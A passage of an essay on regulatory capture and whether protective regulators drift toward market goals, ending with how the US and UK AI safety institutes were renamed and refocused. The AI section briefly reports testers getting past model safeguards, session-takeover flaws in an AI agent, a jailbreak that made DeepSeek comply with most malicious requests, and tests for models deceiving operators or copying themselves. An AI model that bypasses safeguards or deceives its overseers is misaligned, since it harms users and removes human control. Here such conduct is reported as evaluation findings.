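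Suppose a country has about 200 heater fires a year. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 14 in either direction (the square root of 200), so one year's figures can't show whether better inspections prevented ten fires. But if the Heater Safety Office cuts approval times from sixty days to forty, everybody can see the improvement. Changes in the risk of rare disasters are even harder to detect than a drop in fires. If the usual risk is one disaster in fifty years, a director will most likely see none in ten years, whether they halve that risk or double it.

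The British regulators' published approval times fit this explanation, as does the asbestos case, in which the EPA could estimate the costs of a ban but not all of its benefits. Neither case shows that managers moved inspectors to other work, the step that most needs evidence. Managers can also count inspections and fines, so a minister who wants strict enforcement can set targets for those instead.

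In some fields the difference in visibility favours caution. If a regulator approves a drug that injures people, the victims appear on television, but nobody can identify the patients who died because a good drug came two years late. The measurement explanation therefore implies that protection should erode most where harm is slow, scattered or very rare, as with pensions and many chemicals, and last where each failure makes the news, as with air crashes. If concentrated interests were the cause, we would expect protection to erode as much in aviation and medicine as in banking, because aircraft and drug makers are as rich and well organised as banks.

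### Promises to business

Protective laws often need votes from politicians who care about business. Stigler pointed out that politicians cannot stay in office on the votes of everybody who opposes some special favour, because those people agree on little else. Sponsors of a protective law face the same difficulty, so they usually offer firms something in return for support, such as one national standard instead of fifty or a clause about innovation. The concession may matter little at the time, but years later the campaigners have moved on to other causes, while the firms still employ people who remember the bargain and can cite it in the law.

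The American chemicals reform of 2016 shows the exchange at the start of this process, since industry supported stronger federal powers partly to get limits on state rules. REACH may show a later stage. Lawmakers promised in its first article to enhance competitiveness, and nineteen years later heads of government wanted to revise it for the sake of competitiveness. But they might well have wanted this anyway, so it would be useful to know whether they or their officials relied on the clause.

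If this explanation is right, people who ask for weaker protection should cite the original bargain, and laws that passed against united business opposition should last better than laws that business helped to write. The EU's 2001 product safety directive is some evidence against the explanation, because its only stated purpose was safety, yet lawmakers still put the internal market first when they replaced it.

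### The fear that firms will leave

Two governments can each weaken a rule that both would rather keep. If Britain relaxes a rule and France doesn't, some firms may move to Britain, so France relaxes its rule too. Neither then has an advantage, and people in both countries have less protection. A government may do this even if it believes nothing the industry says about the rule, as long as it believes the firms' threat to leave.

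Such rivalry can also arise within a country. Carpenter and Moss mention banks that choose their legal form to get the least rigorous regulator. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two US federal agencies, each supervising a different type of bank, exempted those banks from state mortgage laws. Both agencies depended on fees from their banks and lost that income when a bank switched regulators. Countrywide, then one of the largest American mortgage lenders, switched in 2007. After the financial crisis, Congress abolished the agency Countrywide had moved to.

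Rivalry should weaken a rule more when firms can escape the rule by moving. A bank that moves its trading from London to New York leaves many British rules behind. A chemical company that moves its factory from Germany to India does not escape REACH, because somebody still has to register the substance before importing it into Europe. Rules about where firms operate should therefore erode faster than rules about what they sell. Britain's revival of its competitiveness duty after it left the EU fits this prediction. The EU's recent retreat on chemicals fits less well, though weak checks on imports let firms partly escape the rules by moving abroad. Besides losing firms, governments that worry about an AI race fear that a rival country will get the technology first.

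### What it takes to prove capture

These explanations can overlap. Firms can lobby for an objective that a court later enforces, and a minister who fears losing banks will listen to them more carefully. This overlap makes it easy to call any disappointing decision capture. After the financial crisis and the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, commentators on both left and right blamed capture, often with little evidence. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, called the idea "much-abused" and asked for clearer definitions.

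Carpenter and Moss speak of capture only if regulation repeatedly favours the industry over the public and the industry set out to achieve this. They want anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry deliberately acted to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

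Many famous examples fail to show that industry turned regulation to its own advantage. Olney's letter shows what one railroad lawyer expected the commission to become, not what it did. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the cotton dust limits once they complied. He presumed that the firms liked the barrier the limits created for new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that public support, or the difficulty of changing anything in Washington, could also explain the rule's stability. They cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so a researcher who looks for winners with a lobby will nearly always find some. They think that even the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, probably the best American example, lacks full proof of the industry's role.

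This standard is hard to meet, as a British case shows. Regulators backed away from a plan to name more of the firms they investigate. Firms had openly campaigned against the plan, and they got most of what they wanted. But it is debatable whether the plan served the public, because early publicity can ruin an innocent company. It is also unclear how much the firms achieved by themselves, because ministers opposed the plan too.

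Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real cases, but they think false accusations are currently more common. The standard suits a historian better than a government, which needs much less proof to decide whether to publish its meetings with lobbyists. Their distinction between strong and weak capture is useful for that kind of decision. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. Under weak capture, which they suspect is common, industry influence makes a rule worse, but the rule still benefits the public. Abolishing such a rule would harm the public and might give firms what they had lobbied for.

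### Research on AI companies

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, an early study of capture in AI policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, mostly in the United States. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

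| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about AI systems or publish only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
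| Media capture | Pay for content and cultivate journalists | 7 |

According to the experts, companies set the agenda by telling officials that regulation would hand victory to China, offering their voluntary commitments as a model for the law, and drawing debates into technical detail. A former congressional staffer compared the last of these to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Companies also promote measures of success that suit them. One researcher complained that they treat demographic diversity in generated pictures as the main test of AI ethics, which leaves out the effects of AI on jobs and inequality. If that is right, the industry's interests influence what regulators will later measure.

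Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which is what Stigler would have looked for first. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that technology firms have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, although it warns that many other groups would try to influence a central AI regulator. In contrast to most of the experts, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who regulate in haste will depend on dominant companies for expertise and expose the public to capture.

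Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that they had. There was little binding law to capture in early 2024. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including both harm prevention and competitiveness, so they would have struggled to agree on the public interest that capture is supposed to undermine. The counts in the table reflect the opinions of a small, non-random sample about which channels matter, and the list the experts saw may have influenced their answers.

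*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a later study with a larger sample, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification, which appeared in 16 per cent of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 per cent. This is good evidence that market arguments are common in AI politics, but weaker evidence of capture. The list includes governments "adopting industry framing", which would cover a minister who reached the same view independently, and companies disregarding existing law, which they can do without influencing a regulator. The two people who read each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their differences. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how far capture occurs.

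Tran and colleagues tested a more specific suspicion, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They analysed 2,664 comments that companies, campaigners, universities and others had sent to US federal agencies about 40 AI rules and consultations. For comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. Trade associations, which usually speak for industry, cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did, so companies may leave the more formal arguments to them.

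The result makes it unlikely that AI companies are capturing agencies through written comments alone. It is weaker evidence against their influence in general, because anyone can read and answer a public comment. Companies also lobby in private, where their opponents can't answer them and researchers can seldom find out what they asked for.

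## Were these regimes ever purely protective, and does a market goal weaken protection?

Protective regulation does not always put protection first, and adopting a market goal does not always leave people less safe, though most people who worry about the shift assume both. Companies have sometimes asked for protective rules because the rules helped them sell, and some markets hardly work until a regulator keeps dangerous goods out.

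### Who wanted meat inspection?

In the usual story of American meat inspection, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public in early 1906 with its description of Chicago's packing houses. President Theodore Roosevelt took up the cause, and Congress forced a law on the packers by the end of June. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the law set sanitary standards for companies that shipped meat across state lines and banned adulteration and mislabelling.

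The left-wing historian Gabriel Kolko, in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), began the story a quarter-century earlier, with exports. Italy restricted imports of American pigs in 1879 because of disease, and France and Germany soon did the same. The large packers lost a lot of money, and Congress tried several weaker measures before it passed a strict inspection law in 1891. Within two years, six European countries had lifted their bans on American pork.

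By 1904 government inspectors covered 73 per cent of the large packers' slaughter but hardly reached the small firms, some of which took in animals that inspectors had condemned elsewhere. The large packers wanted the same rules for these competitors. At House hearings in June 1906, their representative said they had always favoured extending inspection. They objected only to the parts of Senator Albert Beveridge's bill that would have made them pay for inspection and put dates on canned meat. They won on both points, and Congress provided $3 million for inspection, almost four times the previous peak. George Perkins, a partner of the banker J. P. Morgan, wrote to Morgan that the law would "practically give them a government certificate for their goods".

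Kolko gives stronger evidence that the packers wanted inspection than that they brought about the law. Newman (2024), in *Playing the Defense*, argues that reformers and politicians started the 1906 bill. The packers lobbied to rewrite it because meat sales were falling and the bill threatened to end their free inspection and impose new costs. Newman, a fellow of the Mises Institute, which promotes free markets, agrees with Kolko that the final law favoured large firms. Another free-market critique, *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko*, calls Kolko's evidence for his wider thesis "surprisingly weak". Gary Libecap's *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* links even the 1891 law to local slaughterhouses' and farmers' fear of the Chicago packers. If that is right, the packers' rivals helped to produce a law that Kolko credits to the packers.

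Other historians take the health motive more seriously. Olmstead and Rhode (2004), in *The “Tuberculous Cattle Trust”*, studied the rules on cattle tuberculosis, which people could catch from milk, and concluded that the rules "arose from genuine health concerns". One dishonest dealer had exposed thousands of dairy herds and families to the disease. Lamoreaux and Coclanis (2019), in *Roundtable Review*, describe Olmstead and Rhode's later book, *Arresting Contagion*, as a heroic tale of federal veterinarians who eradicated devastating animal diseases and improved human health. The economist Marc Law objects that accounts of this kind do not explain why consumers needed regulators when they could go to court. A likely answer is that people who caught tuberculosis could rarely prove which cow had infected them.

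The packers' motives also matter less than they seem to. A certificate had value in Berlin only if inspectors actually rejected diseased animals, so the packers had to accept some protection to get it. Newman reports that in the 1890s they thought inspectors too strict and secretly sold condemned meat to Americans, until Congress penalised the practice in 1895. Congress chose protection in that conflict, even though it had built the system largely for exporters. The packers won the dispute about putting dates on cans, which they opposed because they feared that people would refuse old but edible meat. Taxpayers were the main losers in the dispute about who should pay for inspection. People who ate the meat may even have gained, because the inspectors did not depend on fees from the packers.

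### Where the story starts

Meat inspection is typical, since few if any regimes in this history were purely protective for long. Franklin Roosevelt wanted the securities laws of the 1930s to restore public confidence, Congress put a clause about innovation into its first general chemicals law, and the European Economic Community wrote its first directive on dangerous substances mainly to align national rules.

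That rules out a shift from purely protective goals to market ones. Goal drift is still possible, since it needs only a change in how people rank the goals, but whether a regime appears to have drifted depends on the starting date. European consumer policy appears to drift towards the market if we start with the programme of 1975. European chemicals law moved towards protection from 1967 to 2006, and it mainly retreats only if we start in 2020, with the promise of a "toxic-free environment". British financial regulation seems to drift if we start in 2012, when Parliament had just dropped competitiveness, but not if we start in 2005.

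The years 1975, 2012 and 2020 were all high points for protective ambition, and anything measured from a high point will usually fall. A fairer test would follow the whole record or choose the starting date for reasons unrelated to the result. This is a problem when assessing AI safety institutes, because governments founded the first ones in 2023, when concern about AI had risen sharply. Some decline in protective language since then would be unsurprising even without a lasting shift.

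### How a safety rule can create a market

Newman lists the economist George Akerlof among the writers who defend the 1906 law as public-spirited. Akerlof is better known for explaining why markets for goods with hidden defects can collapse. His 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"* was about used cars, but its argument applies equally well to heaters. Suppose equal numbers of manufacturers make three kinds of heater, which buyers cannot tell apart in the shop.

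| Heater | Worth to a buyer who knew its quality | Cost to make |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | £100 | £70 |
| Doubtful | £60 | £45 |
| Dangerous | £20 | £10 |

Buyers who know only the average value of a heater will pay up to £60. At that price the makers of safe heaters lose £10 on each one, so they stop. The average heater left in the shops is now worth £40, less than the £45 it costs to make a doubtful one, so the makers of doubtful heaters stop too. Only dangerous heaters remain, at £20 or less. Buyers and makers would together have gained £55 from one heater of each kind (30 + 15 + 10), and now they gain £10.

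A law that requires every heater to pass a £5 safety test changes this. Only safe heaters pass, so buyers will again pay up to £100, and each sale produces a gain of £25. The law makes people safer and the market more valuable, so a minister for consumers and a minister for trade would both have reason to vote for it.

Meat exports followed roughly this pattern, although governments rather than shoppers refused the goods. By Newman's figures, American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882, when European countries were closing their markets, and recovered from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900. Many things besides inspection could have affected exports over those eleven years, but inspected packers could charge an eighth to a quarter of a cent more for each product, so buyers apparently valued the inspection stamp.

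Even in the heater example, the two ministers might disagree about whether to ban heaters or label them. If the £5 test led to an honest label instead of a ban, all three kinds could be sold to people who knew what they were getting, and the gain from selling one of each would be £40 (25 + 10 + 5). The trade minister should prefer the label. The consumer minister may prefer the ban, because children living with the heater would not have read the label.

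### Where safety and sales part

The argument changes if somebody other than the buyer is hurt. Suppose a heater costs £70 to make, is worth £100 to its owner and is safe for the owner, but its fumes do £40 of harm to the neighbours. The buyer and the maker gain £30 and the neighbours lose £40, so each sale leaves people £10 worse off in total. A £20 filter would stop the fumes and turn that loss into a £10 gain, but no buyer will pay extra for it. A law requiring the filter would protect the neighbours but shrink the market, because people who value the heater at between £70 and £90 would stop buying it.

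The two goals can also diverge when the harm falls on buyers but nobody notices. For example, a cheap lining might let a manufacturer make a heater for £50 instead of £70 but give some owners cancer thirty years later. If no one connects the two, buyers will choose the cheaper heater and the safe one will disappear. Buyers are already confident, so a safety rule isn't needed to reassure them. An official who cares mainly about sales would have a reason not to investigate the lining, since an announcement would only frighten people.

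Something similar happened in the meat trade. Kolko reports that when *Success Magazine* prepared an article on diseased meat, the federal bureau that ran the inspections advised against publication because it feared for its own reputation and for exports. The article appeared in April 1905. Buyers' confidence depends on what they believe about a product, which may not match how safe it is. Their beliefs stay fairly accurate when they find out about problems quickly, as with food poisoning, but can be wrong for decades with pensions or slow carcinogens.

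Market building should therefore support protection best where harm is quick, traceable and borne by the customer. Many of the harms people fear from AI don't meet these conditions. For example, if a scammer clones a man's voice to steal his mother's savings, the mother is not the customer who bought the cloning software.

### Drug approval and stricter trading partners

Daniel Carpenter, who co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, made a stronger claim for regulation as market building in his essay *Confidence Games* (2010). He argued that drug regulation helps create a market as well as correcting one that already exists. A patient who recovers after taking a pill usually can't tell whether the pill was the reason, and one doctor sees too few patients to know. Since 1962, American law has required companies to show that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe, before they sell it.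 Companies run large trials because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to approve their drugs. The trials give doctors evidence they could not have gathered themselves, so they will prescribe a new drug.

On this view, refusals are good for the market because an approval from an agency that never refuses is worth little. But the argument doesn't establish how strict the FDA should be. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and he thought patients had lost more from this than they gained. Also, because doctors rarely see reviewers' work, they may trust approvals for years after reviewers have become less careful.

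Trade can also push standards up. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how California's strict limits on car exhaust spread. Manufacturers had to build cleaner cars to sell in California, and then had less reason to resist similar rules elsewhere. German carmakers that already fitted catalytic converters for American customers supported tighter European limits in the 1980s, while French and Italian makers of small cars resisted. The mechanism requires a large, rich market with strict rules, and firms that profit when their competitors must follow them too. Germany's ban on American pork, which led to stricter inspection in Chicago, fits this pattern well.

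Vogel's mechanism works much better for regulating what is in a product than how people make it. A German importer could insist on sound pork but had no particular reason to ask about the workers who cut it up. Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* mainly about those workers, and he later complained, as Kolko records, that nobody even pretended he had improved their condition.

### The asymmetry thesis

Fritz Scharpf is less hopeful about market integration's effect on protection. He distinguishes negative integration, which removes national rules that hinder trade, from positive integration, which writes common European ones. His asymmetry thesis is that the EU is much better at negative integration. *The Asymmetry of European Integration* (Scharpf 2009) attributes this to the EU's institutions rather than its politicians' beliefs.

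In 1974 the Court of Justice held that any national trading rule capable of hindering trade between member states, even indirectly or potentially, counted as a barrier. Governments could keep such a rule only if they could justify it to judges. A company can therefore challenge a national rule in court. To replace the rule at European level, the Commission must propose a new one, and a qualified majority of governments and usually the European Parliament must approve it. To override the Court's reading of the treaty, every member state must ratify an amendment. Scharpf concluded that the EU would undermine national protections without being able to rebuild them, whichever parties were in power.

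Martijn van den Brink, Mark Dawson and Jan Zglinski replied in *Revisiting the Asymmetry Thesis* (2023) that this may once have been accurate but no longer is. Since 1993 the Court has left alone most national rules on how and when shops sell goods, provided they do not discriminate. It has also accepted 17 grounds for restricting the free movement of goods that the treaty does not list, and it now defers more often to governments' choices. Internal market legislation has quadrupled since the Maastricht Treaty, and much of it pursues aims such as public health, the environment and data security. They conclude that the EU promotes market-correcting policies more than it used to.

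Their examples vary in strength. In 1979 the Court ruled that Germany could not keep out a French liqueur for containing too little alcohol, and ten years later EU lawmakers set their own minimum alcohol levels for spirits. This shows that legislators can get round the Court, but a minimum alcohol content protects drinkers from very little. The rules on posted workers, whom an employer sends temporarily to another member state, are a better example. After the Court limited what host countries could demand for these workers, lawmakers amended the rules so that host countries could apply most of their own standards on pay and conditions. Several eastern European governments opposed the change.

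Martin Höpner, Susanne Schmidt and Daniel Seikel defended Scharpf in *Asymmetry Resolved?* (2025). In their view, recent protective laws reflect the preferences of the people now in office, which may change, while the institutional bias remains. Cases about goods have become rarer, but those about other freedoms have not, and old rulings still apply without new lawsuits. Lawmakers can agree on safe products more easily than on wages or working conditions. Governments that benefit from the Court's rulings can also refuse to negotiate, because they already have what they want.

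In their reply, *Alive and kicking or barely alive?*, van den Brink, Dawson and Zglinski (2025) argue that nothing could disprove the asymmetry thesis if every liberalising judgment counts as confirming it and every protective law as a passing change of heart. They also point to the AI Act, which regulates a field that had no earlier rulings to correct. Only 12 of the Court's 51 rulings on the free movement of persons from 2020 to 2022 concerned the treaty rights to work or set up a business abroad. The others were about EU legislation, so the Court was mostly enforcing rules that politicians had written.

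Schreurs (2025) takes a middle position in *Social Europe and its limits*. He grants that institutional hurdles and economic differences still constrain EU social policy, but thinks it has had more room over the past two decades. Crespy (2025), in *The asymmetry of EU socio-economic governance*, sees the institutional bias as something politicians created when market-making ideas were dominant, and leaves open whether it will fade.

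The critics have shown that the EU can pass protective laws more easily than Scharpf expected. They neither show nor claim that people are better protected overall, because they did not examine how countries apply the laws. More legislation alone is also weak evidence of better protection, since laws can open markets too. Their argument is compatible with Bartl's finding that the Commission came to justify consumer policy mainly by its benefits for the market, because laws can become more protective even as a government gives more economic reasons for them.

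### How to tell whether protection has weakened

The question that van den Brink and colleagues put to Scharpf's defenders also applies to people who see goal drift. If they count every weaker rule as drift and every stronger one as an exception, they will never have to change their minds. They should therefore say in advance which outcomes for the people a rule protects would count against their view.

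A trend in injuries or losses is not enough to show whether a market goal weakened protection. American asbestos use collapsed after a court struck down the ban, but that had more to do with lawsuits than with the court's decision. It is usually better to compare countries with different rules. Britain and the Netherlands banned sales commissions on investment funds, while Germany did not. If German savers pay more for similar funds, after allowing for the cost of advice and other differences between the countries, the EU's decision not to ban commissions probably left them less protected. If they pay about the same, the decision made little difference.

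Researchers can sometimes make such a comparison within a single agency. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. If the finding is right, it is much stronger evidence than a new mission statement, because it links pressure for speed to patients taking unsafe drugs.

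For pensions or carcinogens, outcomes may take thirty years to appear, so until then protection has to be judged by how regulators decide cases where it conflicts with the market goal. A falling refusal rate may only mean that products have become safer. An agency could instead give its current staff anonymised files from ten years ago, with the old decisions removed. If they approve many products that their predecessors refused, and no new evidence explains the difference, the standard has fallen.

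## How have the British and American AI safety institutes changed?

The British and American governments both founded AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both have since dropped "safety" from the name. Researchers can check whether a drug agency has become more lenient by looking at its refusals, but the institutes have no such record because no company has ever needed their permission to release a model. To find out whether the institutes' purpose has also changed, researchers have to compare the old and new mandates and look at funding, tests and publications.

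### Safety as a route to innovation

The US AI Safety Institute began as a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It was meant to support the department's tasks under President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). Its May 2024 strategy set three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good practice, and to support the organisations that coordinate such work. Its remit included risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

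The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, also gave a market reason for this work. Her slides for a June 2024 meeting state the institute's belief: "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation" (NIST, 2024). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo likewise said that "safety fosters innovation" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement of the strategy.

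This resembles the European argument about confident consumers, with innovation in place of cross-border shopping, and it has similar weaknesses. Many people evidently adopt AI without waiting for official reassurance. ChatGPT gained an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its release in late 2022, before any government had tested it. The argument works better for hospitals and banks, which are responsible for a system's mistakes and may well wait for an independent check before using it.

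It also gives officials little reason to test products that people already trust. The institute's founders valued safety for other reasons too, but a successor who thought safety work slowed innovation could drop that work and still pursue their final goal.

### Two new names in Washington

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Kelly left the next month. On 3 June the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, but in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

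| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Center, from June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main task | Advance the science of AI safety and its use | Serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research |
| Testing | Build a government capability to test frontier models directly | Test models under voluntary agreements with developers |
| Risks | National security, public safety, individual rights | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
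| Foreign rules | Work with countries that uphold human rights, safety and trust | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

Testing changed least, since the 2024 agreements were also voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy, welcomed the announcement for this reason. Its president, Brad Carson, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

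Serving as a "primary point of contact" can be compatible with protection, because testers who cannot demand access to a model have to stay on good terms with the company that owns it. The duty to oppose foreign regulation is harder to reconcile with protection, because it is a job for trade negotiators and can conflict with testing. If the centre found that an American model gives useful help with making a pathogen and published the result, officials in Brussels could cite it in favour of the strict rules that the centre is supposed to resist. The change is an example of layering, because the department added a market goal to a body that went on testing.

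The new list of risks omits individual rights. It also doesn't mention loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, though the words "such as" mean the list could include it. The mandate requires staff to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in the systems of America's adversaries but doesn't require the same for American systems.

The administration has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change came between 21 July 2026, when *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) still used the old name, and 12 October, when *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) used the new one. Early October seems most likely, because Trump, who prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", set up a Super Intelligence Force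 then. The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the second renaming is no evidence of a new purpose.

### Testing continues, publication mostly stops

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their models before release. That November the American institute published the results of joint tests with its British counterpart on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers mostly got round the safeguards they tested, using tricks that were already public.

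The centre continued to find faults in American products after Lutnick renamed it. In 2025 its staff found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web for users. An attack that combined them could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one working day. This is good evidence against drift, because the centre protected users from a flaw in a leading American company's product and then told the public.

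A September 2025 report on the Chinese company DeepSeek is harder to interpret. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. People considering DeepSeek needed to know this, and American companies could use it in their sales pitches. An institute would have had reason to publish the report whether it was trying to protect the public or build a market, so we can't tell from its publication which aim took priority.

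In 2026 the US government gained access to more models and told the public less about them. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let it see models before release. In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what the leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). But the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The assessment may have been left over from before the order, or an exception to it. If the centre keeps publishing the weaknesses of Chinese models while withholding those of American ones, its reports will do more to help American companies sell their models than to inform the public.

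In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, described a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. The administration had hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) found no explanation. The head of NIST is now also the acting director.

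The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That is roughly 3 cents per American, compared with more than a dollar per Briton. The renaming did not cause this, since Congress had provided up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, when Biden was president. Nor does the industry seem to be keeping the centre poor, because OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. (A company may of course prefer a well-funded tester with no legal powers to a regulator that has them.)

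The White House has taken more control of the centre. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might now alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money.

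Outsiders see too little of the testing to check which of them is right. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over this secrecy, Hale (2026) reported in September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents on how the voluntary tests work, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

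### What left the British remit

The British institute started with a broader and more ambitious mission, which was to keep sudden progress in AI from catching Britain, or humanity as a whole, off guard. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers listed four kinds of test:

- whether a model could help criminals or terrorists, for example with cyberattacks or biological weapons;
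- its effects on society, including manipulation, loss of privacy and biased answers;
- how well its safeguards hold up against attack;
- whether it might escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

The founders also said that the institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for decisions to release one. They already had a market goal, and wrote that the institute would "pave the way for increased adoption" by making advanced AI safer. But they kept the promotion of AI separate from testing. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the institute took over an earlier taskforce's safety research, while officials elsewhere in the technology ministry kept the taskforce's other job of finding uses for AI in public services.

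On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team to study criminal misuse, such as fraud and the making of child abuse images. It said the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech", and would raise public confidence in AI, which would speed up adoption and so bring growth. Kelly had made almost exactly this argument the year before, though by February 2025 her institute was under a new government that was about to abandon it.

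The same press release announced a partnership with Anthropic to use AI in public services and help the economy grow. A separate government unit negotiated the partnership, but the government was now seeking help from a company whose models its institute had to test.

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, experts worried that ministers were "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's remarks on growth closely matched those of the new US administration, whose vice president, JD Vance, had warned that week against being too cautious about AI.

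The critics were right that the government had dropped something from the institute's founding list, which had included biased answers. But it dropped less than they feared, and the institute continued to do research on society that had little to do with spies or weapons. In December 2025 it published a long report on trends in advanced AI, including a survey that found a third of British adults had used AI for emotional support or company. That month its researchers also published an experiment on political persuasion with nearly 77,000 participants, in which the methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

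The institute also continued work that does not help to sell AI, except perhaps in the very long run. It kept testing for the most serious dangers, and its December report found that models could complete half of a set of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from less than a tenth two years earlier. Testers had found ways round the safeguards of every system they examined, though on some newer models it took them hours instead of minutes. The institute's idea of "security" also included the risk of losing control of AI. In July 2025 it had launched a £15 million fund with partners for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

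People harmed by biased systems did lose a potential ally in this institute, which will probably not investigate why software wrongly rejected somebody's job application. But it could never have ordered the employer to stop using the software, and the British regulators for equality and data protection can still act.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the technology ministry. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the promotion of AI in public services. A new AI Taskforce close to the prime minister would pursue AI's opportunities for growth. The institute had already shared a ministry with the promoters of AI since 2023, so the move is weak evidence of a turn towards the market. The main change is that the institute is now closer to the prime minister. It now gives its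 mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and does not mention growth.

The word "safety" has become less popular beyond these two countries too. The international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States launched in 2024, renamed itself in December 2025 as a network for measurement, evaluation and science.

### Who may test an American model?

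British testers need the goodwill of American companies, and in September 2026 they learned that they also need the American government's. The White House, through the national cyber director's office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until US officials had reviewed them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first, and added, "Because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also mentioned the administration's worries about cyberattacks.

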